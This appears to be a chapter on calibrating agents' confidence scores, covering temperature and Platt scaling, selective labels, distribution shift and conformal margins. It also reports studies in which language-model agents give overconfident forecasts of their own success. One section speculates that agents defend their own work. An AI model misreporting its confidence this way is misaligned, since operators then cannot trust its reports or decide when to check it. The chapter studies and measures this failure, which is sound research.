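Designers can correct a biased score without retraining the agent. With the record above, they could display 0.84 wherever the agent computes 0.95. *Temperature scaling* makes a similar correction with a single number, the temperature T in the softmax formula, which designers choose to fit recorded outcomes. They change only the displayed score, so the agent picks the same action as before. If the boat's agent chooses between two routes, raising T from 1 to 1.78 lowers 0.95 to 0.84, 0.75 to 0.65 and 0.55 to 0.53. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.03, but the two lower scores are now too low because one value of T cannot fit all three groups.

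Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), where they applied it to programs that classify images and documents. They found that the large networks of the time were overconfident, unlike the smaller ones of a decade earlier. They attributed this to training, in which a network that already classifies almost every example correctly can still reduce its error by raising its confidence. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that the data used to choose T came from the same distribution as the data the network would later classify.

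An agent's action probabilities may need more than a change of scale, since no temperature will bring the boat's score in the shoals below its score in open water. *Platt scaling*, an older method, can at least start from any kind of score. It fits two numbers, a and b, to a record of successes and failures and displays

1 / (1 + e^−(a·score + b)).

However, as long as a is positive, decisions keep their order, so a score that ranks the shoals above open water will still do so.

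Zollo and Zemel tested two corrections designed for robots. Their baseline score is the average probability of the robot's chosen movements, calculated before it starts to move. The first correction averages this score over 20 rewordings of the instruction written by a language model, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". It cut the ECE of one policy, OpenVLA, by up to about 40%, so part of the miscalibration had come from the wording of the instruction. The second correction applies Platt scaling separately to each of the arm's seven dimensions of movement, because the ECE was up to twice as high in some dimensions as in others. In some cases, this lowered the ECE by almost 20% compared with ordinary Platt scaling. Both results come from simulated tasks similar to those in training.

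### Twenty steps at 0.95

A rescue may take 20 decisions. If each decision has a 0.95 probability of being right, the outcomes are independent and one wrong decision ruins the rescue, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. So an operator who sees "95%" at all 20 steps is watching a rescue that will probably fail. Averaging the step scores doesn't help, because the average is also 0.95. When Zollo and Zemel tried a running average, even the trials with the lowest averages had high scores near the end of the task, and almost none of those trials succeeded.

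Multiplying the scores works only if the steps really are independent. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, the pair succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. A score of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and the product is 0.25 in both cases, which is wrong each time. In general, two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ both succeed with probability

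p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a 0.95 chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.93, not the 0.90 obtained by multiplying. Positive correlation is plausible for a boat, since an agent that has misread the chart will make several bad turns on the same trip. Failures then cluster in fewer trips, and the product is too low. Lin and colleagues measured the same pattern for language-model agents in a simulated household.

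The exact chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Few records are long enough to estimate these chances well for later steps, because at 0.95 per step only about 377 of 1,000 trips reach the twentieth decision without an error. The product equals the trip's chance of success only if no error can be repaired, and a boat that misses a channel can often turn back.

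The more promising approach is to predict whether the whole task will succeed, rather than score each step, and to update the prediction as the task unfolds. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) proved that when only success earns a point, the agent's value function is the prediction with the best Brier score at each moment. Designers can therefore train a calibrated score with the methods that train the agent. Their procedure moves each prediction towards the next one, and the last one towards the actual result. If the score usually rises to 0.9 once the boat clears the headland, training moves the score just before the headland towards 0.9.

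Such training needs a record of how whole tasks ended, not just of which individual actions were correct. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that moves without holding anything. Whether its gripper is open makes no difference, so a policy that imitates people who opened and closed it at random will be only 50% sure of an action that cannot affect the outcome. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that a robot can also keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp, because imitating demonstrations does not teach it whether its behaviour will succeed. Zollo and Zemel saw this affect calibration, which improved until about the middle of a task, as the robot gathered information, and then levelled off or worsened. The policy could still be sure of its next movement after a failure was beyond repair.

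### When the operator removes the evidence

Operators distort the recorded success rate when they take over the decisions that look likely to fail. Suppose the boat's agent scores 100 decisions at 0.6, and 60 of them would succeed if it carried them all out. The operator takes over the 50 that look worst, and the agent succeeds at 45 of the other 50. The recorded success rate for decisions scored 0.6 is now 90%, so the score looks much too low even though it was calibrated.

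A designer who trusted the log would raise the score to 0.9. An operator who then saw "90%" might stop checking and accept all 100, of which 40 would fail. The log would be even more misleading if it included successes that came after the operator took over as the agent's own.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial, so a risk score can be checked only against the people the judge released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) formalizes the problem. Let X be what the agent observes, Y the outcome and D = 1 the human decision to let the case go ahead. The log then gives Pr(Y | X, D = 1), the success rate among cases that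 a person allowed, rather than Pr(Y | X), the rate among all cases.

The operator deciding whether to take over needs the 0.6 rate, while a hospital that hears only about boats already on their way needs the 0.9 rate. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines *selective calibration* for purposes like the hospital's, as calibration among the cases that a filter lets through. Either rate is misleading if it is displayed as the other.

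Weighting can recover the success rate across all decisions if the operator lets some of the bad-looking ones through. In the example, 15 of the 50 that look worst would have succeeded. Suppose the operator picks 10 of those 50 at random, lets the agent carry them out, and 3 succeed. The raw log shows 48 successes in 60 decisions, or 80%. Counting each of the 10 five times, because it stands for five similar decisions, gives 45 + 15 = 60 successes in 100. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested weighting on simulated data with a perfectly calibrated model. When the chance of observing an outcome depended on the outcome itself, the model appeared to predict too much or too little risk, and weighting restored the true calibration curve.

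Weighting can't help where the operator always intervenes, because the agent never finishes alone and so there are no outcomes to weight. The 2018 paper on expert consistency argues that this will be common, because experts tend to agree about the clearest cases. Few rescue services would let a boat continue towards rocks to collect the missing outcomes. They could restart a simulator from the moment of each takeover and let the agent finish there, though they would have to trust the simulator. They could also ask experienced crews what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgments in this way to predict neurological recovery, and treats them as imperfect guesses, separate from the observed outcomes.

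### Calibrated over a year, wrong in a storm

Even a complete log describes only the conditions in which the agent collected it. Suppose the boat's agent scores every route at 0.8. Over a year, 80% of its trips are in calm weather and succeed 90% of the time, and 20% are in storms and succeed 40% of the time. The score is calibrated over the year, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In a week of storms, the score is twice the true success rate, even though only the mix of trips has changed. Real conditions come in such runs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that weather persists for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so the conditions a car meets on a wet road aren't a random sample of that data.

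Several recent studies measured how much worse calibration is on new tasks. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained predictors of success on some of a robot arm's tasks and tested them on others. For a real Franka arm, an existing type of predictor had a Brier score of 0.220 on the tasks it had trained on and 0.288 on new ones. Their own training method lowered these scores to 0.150 and 0.215. Each task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so the best guess without other information was a constant 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. On new tasks, the existing predictor did worse than that guess and the improved one did somewhat better.

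Changed conditions can also make a score too low. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that watches a robot's attempt at a task and estimates whether it succeeded. Its ECE rose from 0.032 on the robot it was built for to 0.148 in unfamiliar settings, where its scores were often lower than the true success rates. The effect also varies between systems. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared programs that find cars and people in road scenes. Programs from the YOLO family stayed well calibrated both in clear weather and at night, while another program's ECE rose from an already poor 0.438 in clear weather to 0.579 at night. Both papers tested perception, so their results apply only indirectly to a driving policy's own score, though a perception program's errors carry over to any policy that acts on its output.

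A change in the agent can invalidate its calibration, just as a change in the weather can. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) studied a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see after each movement. They kept the model and the physics fixed and varied only the mix of movements, from mostly small ones to mostly large ones. The model's predictions came with error margins meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. The margins did so 90.2% of the time when the mix was unchanged, but only 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0% of the time as the mix shifted further. An update that made the boat's agent bolder could therefore invalidate its calibration even in familiar waters. Mittal and Gupta produced the shift by resampling 192 recorded movements, so their results are better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the effect in service.

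### Ensembles and error margins as a remedy

Disagreement within an *ensemble*, a set of trained copies of an agent or its model, is an obvious sign of unfamiliar conditions. *UNIQ* (2026) summarises earlier work in which disagreement was low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data. It adds that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task, so the same figure may mean a large error for one robot and a small one for another.

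*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured both properties on a published model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The model has five members, and their disagreement ranked its errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps ahead, where 1 would be perfect order. But the error bars were much too narrow. Bars of one standard deviation should contain the truth 68% of the time, and at 100 steps they contained it 4.6% of the time. This was partly because the software started every member's next step from the average of all five predictions, so their errors built up over time while their disagreement did not. When each member continued from its own prediction instead, the bars contained the truth 33% of the time. Rescaling the bars on recorded data restored the 68%, but wider bars meant to contain the truth 95% of the time still did so too rarely, which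 means the rare large errors remained understated.

Singh's experiment used one robot with one gait and did not test unfamiliar terrain, but it does show why claims of good calibration need checking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, measures "calibration" mainly by the rank correlation between uncertainty and success rate. A policy whose scores were all 40 points too high could still get a perfect result on that test.

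In *conformal prediction*, designers collect the model's errors on recorded cases, find the size that 90% of them do not exceed, and put a margin of that width around every new prediction. If new cases come from the same mix as the recorded ones, the margins will contain the truth at least 90% of the time, even for a bad model, because its larger errors produce wider margins. This guarantee is an average over all cases, so the margins can contain the truth less often in particular conditions, as with the boat's 0.8 in a storm. Mittal and Gupta's experiment used conformal margins, and the share of cases in which they contained the truth fell from 90.2% to 55.0%.

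They also tested a correction. If designers know how much more common each kind of movement has become, they can give the matching recorded cases more weight when they compute the margin. This raised coverage from 55.0% back to 91.0%, and weights that a simple program estimated from unlabelled data raised it to 90.9%. After weighting, however, 500 recorded cases carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. The method also requires that every movement in the new mix occurs somewhere in the old one, and that the same movement has the same effect as before. The experiment guaranteed both conditions, but a storm could break them.

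Designers who cannot estimate the new mix can widen the margins in advance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated margins for predicting where road users will go, using only drivers who were going straight. When drivers were turning, the margins contained their true position 66.9% of the time instead of 90%. A version that allowed for a shift of up to 8 metres reached 91.8%, but the margin's radius grew from 20.3 to 31.1 metres. A region 62 metres across is wider than most roads, so an operator would learn little from it except that the prediction is poor.

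Refitting the score on examples from the new conditions works better than either approach, when such examples exist. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) scores a robot's progress by how closely it resembles successful demonstrations, then uses Platt scaling to turn the score into a probability of success. In simulation, the researchers changed the objects, lighting, camera positions and starting poses, and refitted Platt scaling's two parameters on labelled trials from each changed set of tasks. The average ECE after refitting was between 0.02 and 0.04. On a physical robot, it averaged 0.10 over 151 trials and was worst, at 0.16, for folding towels, which the robot managed half the time. Results are poorer without fresh labels. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that when sensor data became corrupted, a driving system's object detector was about as badly calibrated with ordinary recalibration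 as without it. Corrections that took account of how unusual each object looked did better.

### "The score fails when it is needed most"

These results support a serious objection to confidence scores, which is that they are likely to be accurate in familiar situations but misleading in unfamiliar ones, where operators need them most. In familiar situations, the agent's general record is already a fair guide. Calibration requires a record of similar situations, and unfamiliar situations have no such record. The agent's decisions and its score also usually share their training, so they are likely to go wrong together.

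A score that doesn't match the success rate can still rank decisions correctly. An operator with six boats in a storm mainly needs to know which one to look at, and the robot model that Singh examined had a nearly perfect ranking even though its error bars were far too small. If the ranking holds, the scale is easy to correct, since Huang and colleagues needed only two numbers to do it. Designers can also foresee many of the conditions that matter, such as night, rain and heavy seas, and collect trials in them before the agent goes into service.

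That reply is convincing for conditions that somebody has sampled but overstated for new ones, where the order of the scores can deteriorate along with their scale. In the tests on the real Franka arm, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also measured how often a predictor gave a failed attempt a higher risk than a successful one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The rate for the existing type of predictor fell from 71% on familiar tasks to 57% on new ones, and the rate for their improved version fell from 80% to 68%. Refitting also requires labelled failures from the new conditions, which are easy to produce in a simulator but very expensive at sea.

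When a storm is the first of its kind, the operator has no reliable percentage and no record to use in correcting it. At most, the agent can warn that the situation is outside its record, based on disagreement between its copies or on how unusual the sensor readings are. This warning gives the operator a reason to disregard the percentage but doesn't provide a replacement.

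## Confidence stated by language-model agents

A language-model agent's *stated confidence* is the answer it gives when asked how sure it is. For example, if an operator sees an agent about to delete a folder and asks how sure it is that nobody needs the files, it may reply "80%". Getting this figure takes one extra question and no access to the model's inner workings. But the model produces the figure the same way it produces the rest of its text, by choosing likely words one after another, and this does not guarantee that 80% of such deletions turn out to be harmless.

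### Four ways to get a score

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, sorts the methods for getting a confidence score from an agent into four families. The simplest is to ask the agent, and the question can take several forms. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, gave the model the transcript of its own run and asked it whether the run had succeeded, yes or no, and the probability that its answer was right. They counted a "no" with a probability of 0.9 as a confidence of 0.1 that the run had succeeded.

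Another group of methods uses *token probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Suppose the agent's delete command consists of four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98. Their product, the sequence probability, is 0.55. Longer commands tend to have lower products, so researchers often take the root that matches the number of tokens, here the fourth root, which gives 0.86. Both figures are forms of action confidence, so they fall when two commands would work equally well, as the boat's score did at the island. Many commercial services don't give customers access to token probabilities.

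Designers can instead run the same task several times and measure how well the runs agree. One of Bouchard and Chauhan's measures compares the set of action types in the original run, S, with the sets in m repeats:

consistency = (1/m) Σⱼ |S ∩ Sⱼ| / |S ∪ Sⱼ|.

The fraction is the number of action types that both runs used, divided by the number that either used. If the original run searched, read and deleted, and a repeat searched, read and archived, they share two of four types and score 0.5. A looser measure uses another language model to judge from both transcripts whether the runs reached the same outcome. Repeats multiply the computation needed, and designers must run them on a copy of the disk, because a folder deleted in one run would be missing from the next. The runs may also all make the same mistake, as the members of an ensemble can.

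Methods in the last family train a separate predictor on past runs whose success or failure is known. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, reduce each run to 48 features, most of them based on token probabilities. The features describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how much they fluctuate within a step, their values at the start and end, and how long the run is. The predictor is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one, each with its own weight. The researchers chose a simple formula because labelled runs are hard to obtain. With 100 to 400 runs to learn from, it had lower and steadier errors than the neural networks in the comparison.

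### From one answer to a fifty-step run

An early mistake in a long task can leave an agent confident in its later steps. If an agent opens the wrong folder at step 2, it may then list the files correctly, confirm that they are old, and write a command to delete them. A confidence score taken from this last step will be high because the command fits everything the agent has read. Zhang and colleagues give this as one of several reasons why methods built for single answers fall short on agents. Tools also add errors from outside the model, such as an outdated web page or a service that stops responding, and the operator's request may not have specified which folder to clear.

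Designers have to decide which steps to score and how to combine the results, and this choice can matter more than the scoring method. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the *AUROC*, which is how often a successful run scores higher than a failed one (0.5 for guessing). When Bouchard and Chauhan scored Qwen3.5-9B on simulated telecom support, the sequence probability of its first action had an AUROC of 0.23, so failed runs usually scored higher. Averaging the sequence probability over all its actions gave an AUROC of 0.73.

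The length of a run can also pass for confidence. Matsnev combined the confidence that GPT-5.1 stated at each step of simulated household chores by multiplying the figures, and got an AUROC of 0.91. Random numbers in place of the model's figures gave 0.92, and one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96. Failed runs were longer, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step, so the score was in effect counting steps. (The paper defines the score as a geometric mean, which would not shrink in this way, but the reported errors fit a plain product.)

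Lin and colleagues similarly found, in runs of up to 50 steps with four models, that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also checked calibration at fixed points in the runs and found overconfidence that appeared only late, which pooling all the steps had hidden. An operator who knew only the pooled figure would trust the late scores too much.

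### Forecasts for 100 software repairs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether agents can forecast their own success. Three models were given 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro collection, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files and automated tests decide whether it works. Separate agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, they could read the code but not run it. During the work, they read the record so far. Afterwards, they reviewed the finished change, or *patch*, with either a neutral instruction or one to look for bugs.

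| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Neutral review of the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Bug-hunting review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Nearly every forecast was too high, and the neutral reviews hardly separated good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Reviewers scored 72% of the failed patches at 70% or more. Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better in all three models (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although those agents had less information. Each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.12 or more, so the difference may be chance.

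The forecasts fell during the work, but the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. An operator watching the number drop would therefore learn roughly how far the run had got, and little about whether it would succeed. By the three-quarter mark, Claude's forecasts were below its true success rate.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped, but raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. In one failed patch, a one-line fix was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier. The neutral reviewer gave the patch 85% confidence. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

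Not every improvement came from such discoveries. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction lowered scores almost equally for working and broken patches, by 11 and 12 points. Platt scaling of the neutral scores calibrated them much better than the instruction did, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 against 0.30. But when scores barely separate working patches from broken ones, Platt scaling pushes them all towards the same figure, here about 35%. With Claude, the instruction lowered scores by 16 points for broken patches and 8 for working ones, which would be a gain in discrimination if it holds up in a larger sample.

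A vote among models did not help either. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### The agent that defends its own work

The figures may be so high because an agent that has already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticise it. Matsnev, who found overconfidence in five other models, suggests this as an interpretation of the results but did not test it. The explanation is appealing because people also justify actions they have committed to.

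The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues partly tests whether commitment caused the overconfidence. Forecasts were between 35 and 77 points too high even before the agents had done any work to be committed to. For Gemini and Claude, these forecasts were higher than the reviews of finished patches. Commitment should also make confidence grow as an agent takes more steps in its approach, but confidence fell in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs. The reviewers had no work of their own to defend, since each was a fresh agent that had not written the patch.

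In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini reviewers both gave higher confidence scores to patches written by GPT. GPT reviewers gave GPT's patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini reviewers gave them 91% and 72%. These scores may reflect the better quality of GPT's patches, which its higher success rate suggests, so they don't clearly show that models favor their own work. Reviewers were overconfident about both models' patches.

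Overconfidence therefore does not require commitment, though commitment may still add to it. The direct test would be to ask the agent that had just written a patch and a fresh copy of that agent the same question about it. For part of the pattern, Kaddour and colleagues instead favour the explanation that a plausible-looking solution distracts from the difficulty of the task. For a change to a web browser's dark mode, the agent that had seen only the task gave 45% and named the main risk, an exact setting that it could not look up. The reviewer saw tidy code that appeared to supply the setting and gave 82%, but that patch also failed. Distraction by a plausible solution can't explain the 99% that Gemini gave before any code existed, which Kaddour and colleagues describe as a reluctance to express uncertainty at all.

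### Search results and error messages

Tools can raise or lower an agent's confidence in a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with instructions for using a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for mathematics. They measured the model's average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three setups.

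| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool by instruction | Trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Their explanation is that code can visibly fail. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which is a sign that the model's approach may be wrong. A search engine almost always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the model treats the search itself as evidence.

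The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both the tool and the subject, so some of the contrast may come from the difference between trivia and mathematics. It also used only one small model. Even when its overconfidence was "reduced", the model stated 87% confidence in answers that were all wrong. An operator could reasonably be more suspicious of a confident answer that rests only on a search, as long as they don't take a successful program run as proof, since code that runs without an error can still compute the wrong thing.

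Xuan and colleagues then tried to train the overconfidence away. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so a confident guess costs nothing. An earlier method adds a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = c − λ(q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that has a chance p of being right does best by reporting q = p, and then earns p − λp(1 − p) on average. On a hard question with p = 0.1 and λ = 1, that is only 0.01. Giving a useless answer with a confidence of zero earns 0, so the agent has almost no reason to try. In the experiment, training with λ = 1 cut the small model's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The agent had become honest partly by failing more often.

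Their own reward always scores a correct answer above a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is at least 1, and a wrong one earns −β₂q², which is at most 0. (If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this is the earlier formula scaled up, with λ = β/(1 + β), and the separation amounts to giving calibration less weight than correctness.) With this reward, the model had an accuracy of 46% and an ECE of 0.30. On a set of factual questions it had not trained on, the ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, so its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy and better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration also improved on a live commercial search service.

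Calibration improved less in mathematics, where the expected calibration error (ECE) on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell only from 0.69 to 0.57. Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning ability limits how well it can judge its own answers. All the models they trained had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Only people who can retrain a model can use the method.

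### Which scores put runs in the right order

Operators can still use confidence scores that are far too high to decide which runs to check first. Matsnev found this for GPT-5.1 on some tasks. The confidence the model stated at the last step had an AUROC of 0.86 for simulated online shopping and 0.85 for household chores, but 0.42 on copies of real websites, slightly worse than guessing. Including the agent's earlier confidence reports in its history changed the AUROC to 0.81 for shopping, 0.95 for chores and 0.71 for the website copies. In every case the scores exceeded the success rates, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.24 and 0.66.

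Low confidence can have different causes, so Matsnev's own method has the agent report its confidence in the action and its doubt about the request as separate scores. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because thousands of shirts match or because nobody specified a colour. The operator can help with the first problem by checking the agent's choice and solve the second by answering a question. The agent stops to ask one when its doubt about the request reaches 0.5.

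To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks. With a single score, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 30% of the incomplete shopping requests. With two scores, it asked on 83%, and 69% of its questions concerned requests that were incomplete. GPT-5.1 hardly benefited from the second score and asked about only 11% of the incomplete shopping requests. Reporting two scores also seems to lower the average success rate, which fell across all models and tasks from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes this to the agents spending part of their reasoning on the scores. The transcripts fit that explanation, although the difference is small.

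If designers have access to token probabilities and some labelled runs, they can train a predictor that does better than the agent's stated confidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.59 for stated confidence, compared with 0.10 and 0.71 for their predictor. Temperature scaling of the last step's token probabilities achieved much of the same improvement in calibration, lowering their ECE from 0.42 to 0.14, but left the AUROC at 0.61. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the predictor had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence, but its AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.61, so an operator would have had accurate percentages but little help in deciding which answers to reject.

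Bouchard and Chauhan compared three families of confidence scores that need no training, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Agreement between repeated runs was often the best predictor of success, especially when the researchers compared the sets of action types or had another model judge whether the outcomes matched. Among methods that need little computation, asking the model to assess its own transcript worked best in most settings. How well token probabilities predicted success depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across turns. No family was reliable for every model and task, so designers would have to test a score on their own agent and tasks before displaying it.

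### A measured record in place of the agent's statement

Newer models seem to state more accurate confidence, at least on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, the latest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 research tasks from a collection called GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, five times each. After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, especially in the Claude family, and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

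Discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, improved less. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it was worse. In the airline tasks it generally improved, but from a very low level. An operator who kept only the runs with the highest stated confidence would have raised the success rate modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and hardly at all for most other models. All the agents were also severely overconfident on these tasks, though the newer Claude models were somewhat less so.

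These results make it hard to call any model well calibrated in general. Claude Opus 4.5 stood out for its calibration on GAIA, but its forecasts for software patches were 34 points too high. The contrast between tools doesn't hold consistently either, because the agents were better calibrated on GAIA, which requires a lot of web browsing, than with an airline database that returns definite results.

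Some apparent overconfidence comes from grading errors. In the airline collection, 24 of the original 50 tasks contained mistakes such as wrong answer keys. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if that solution is graded as wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, measured calibration improved for almost every agent.

Since agents' statements can mislead, Rabanser and colleagues ask whether operators would judge an agent more accurately if they saw its measured reliability instead. They leave this question to future research. A display might show that the agent completed 62 of its last 100 tasks of this type, how often repeated attempts had the same result, and how much the success rate fell when someone reworded the request. These figures describe what the agent did, so they do not depend on its ability to assess itself.

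A measured record would miss what is special about a particular task. It would have given the dark-mode repair, a browser task, the same success rate as any other, whereas the agent that read the task named the setting that might go wrong. Someone must also decide which past tasks are similar enough to count. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose agent will encounter, so there is no fixed mix of tasks over which to compute a rate. The record may also no longer apply after an update to the model or its tools.

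Unlike the agent's record, its stated confidence can respond to details of the case, but it may be wrong by 40 points and may hardly differ between successes and failures. Designers could combine the two by replacing the stated confidence with the agent's past success rate at that level of confidence. In a hypothetical case from Rabanser and colleagues, a code reviewer's warnings are correct 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, so the screen could display 55%. The usefulness of this correction depends on how well the agent's stated confidence separates good runs from bad. If it doesn't separate them, the corrected figure will be close to the agent's average success rate every time.

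How much a record can tell an operator depends on whether the agent's failures repeat. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times and computing

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the success rate on one task. Consider two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so p is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task, and its consistency is 0.04. With the first agent, an operator could learn from the record which kinds of task to refuse. With the second, no record of past tasks would show which run is about to fail. Outcome consistency was low in all 15 models.

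## What a calibrated score is worth to an operator

An agent that scores every route at 75% is perfectly calibrated if 75% of the routes succeed, but its scores don't help an operator choose which routes to check. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats this constant score as the weakest form of calibration, in which the agent puts all cases into one group and reports the group's average success rate. In the strongest form, the agent reports a separate success rate for each situation it can distinguish. An operator who knows only that a score is calibrated therefore can't tell whether it will help them decide what to check.

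### Measuring discrimination

The missing property is discrimination, which the AUROC measures. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, suppose that the operator accepts every route scored above some cut-off, and lower the cut-off step by step. At each step, plot the share of right routes accepted against the share of wrong routes accepted. The area under the curve, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out, equals

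AUROC = Pr(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ Pr(C⁺ = C⁻),

where C⁺ is the score of a randomly drawn right decision and C⁻ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) likens this to betting that the right decision has the higher score, with ties counting as half a win. A constant score ties every time, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The labels in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, which stood for 0.9 and 0.6, are better at separating right proposals from wrong ones. The higher label appeared on 60% of the right proposals and 20% of the wrong ones. If one right and one wrong proposal are picked at random, the right one has the higher label with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and both have the same label with a probability of 0.44. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

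AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so labels of 0.99 and 0.80 on the same missions would also give 0.70. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme example with two predictors that are both right 65% of the time. One always reports 65% confidence and the other always reports 99%. Both have the same AUROC, but software that stops for a human when confidence is below 90% would stop every time for the first and never for the second.

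*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets in which an AI model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. It suggests that better calibration methods would help people and AI together outperform either alone. That seems too optimistic for methods that only rescale the scores, such as Platt scaling, because right and wrong answers would be just as hard to tell apart by score.

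### A choice between two plans

Suppose exactly one of two plans is right and the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. The agent proposes Plan A with a calibrated score of p. An operator who accepts is right with probability p, and one who switches to Plan B is right with probability 1 − p. An operator with no other information should choose the plan more likely to be right, so the score changes the decision only when it falls below 0.5.

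With 0.9 and 0.6 in equal shares, always accepting gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The best use of the score also gives an accuracy of 0.75, because switching to the other option when the score is 0.6 would be right only 40% of the time. Although the score has an AUROC of 0.70, it does not on its own change what the operator should do.

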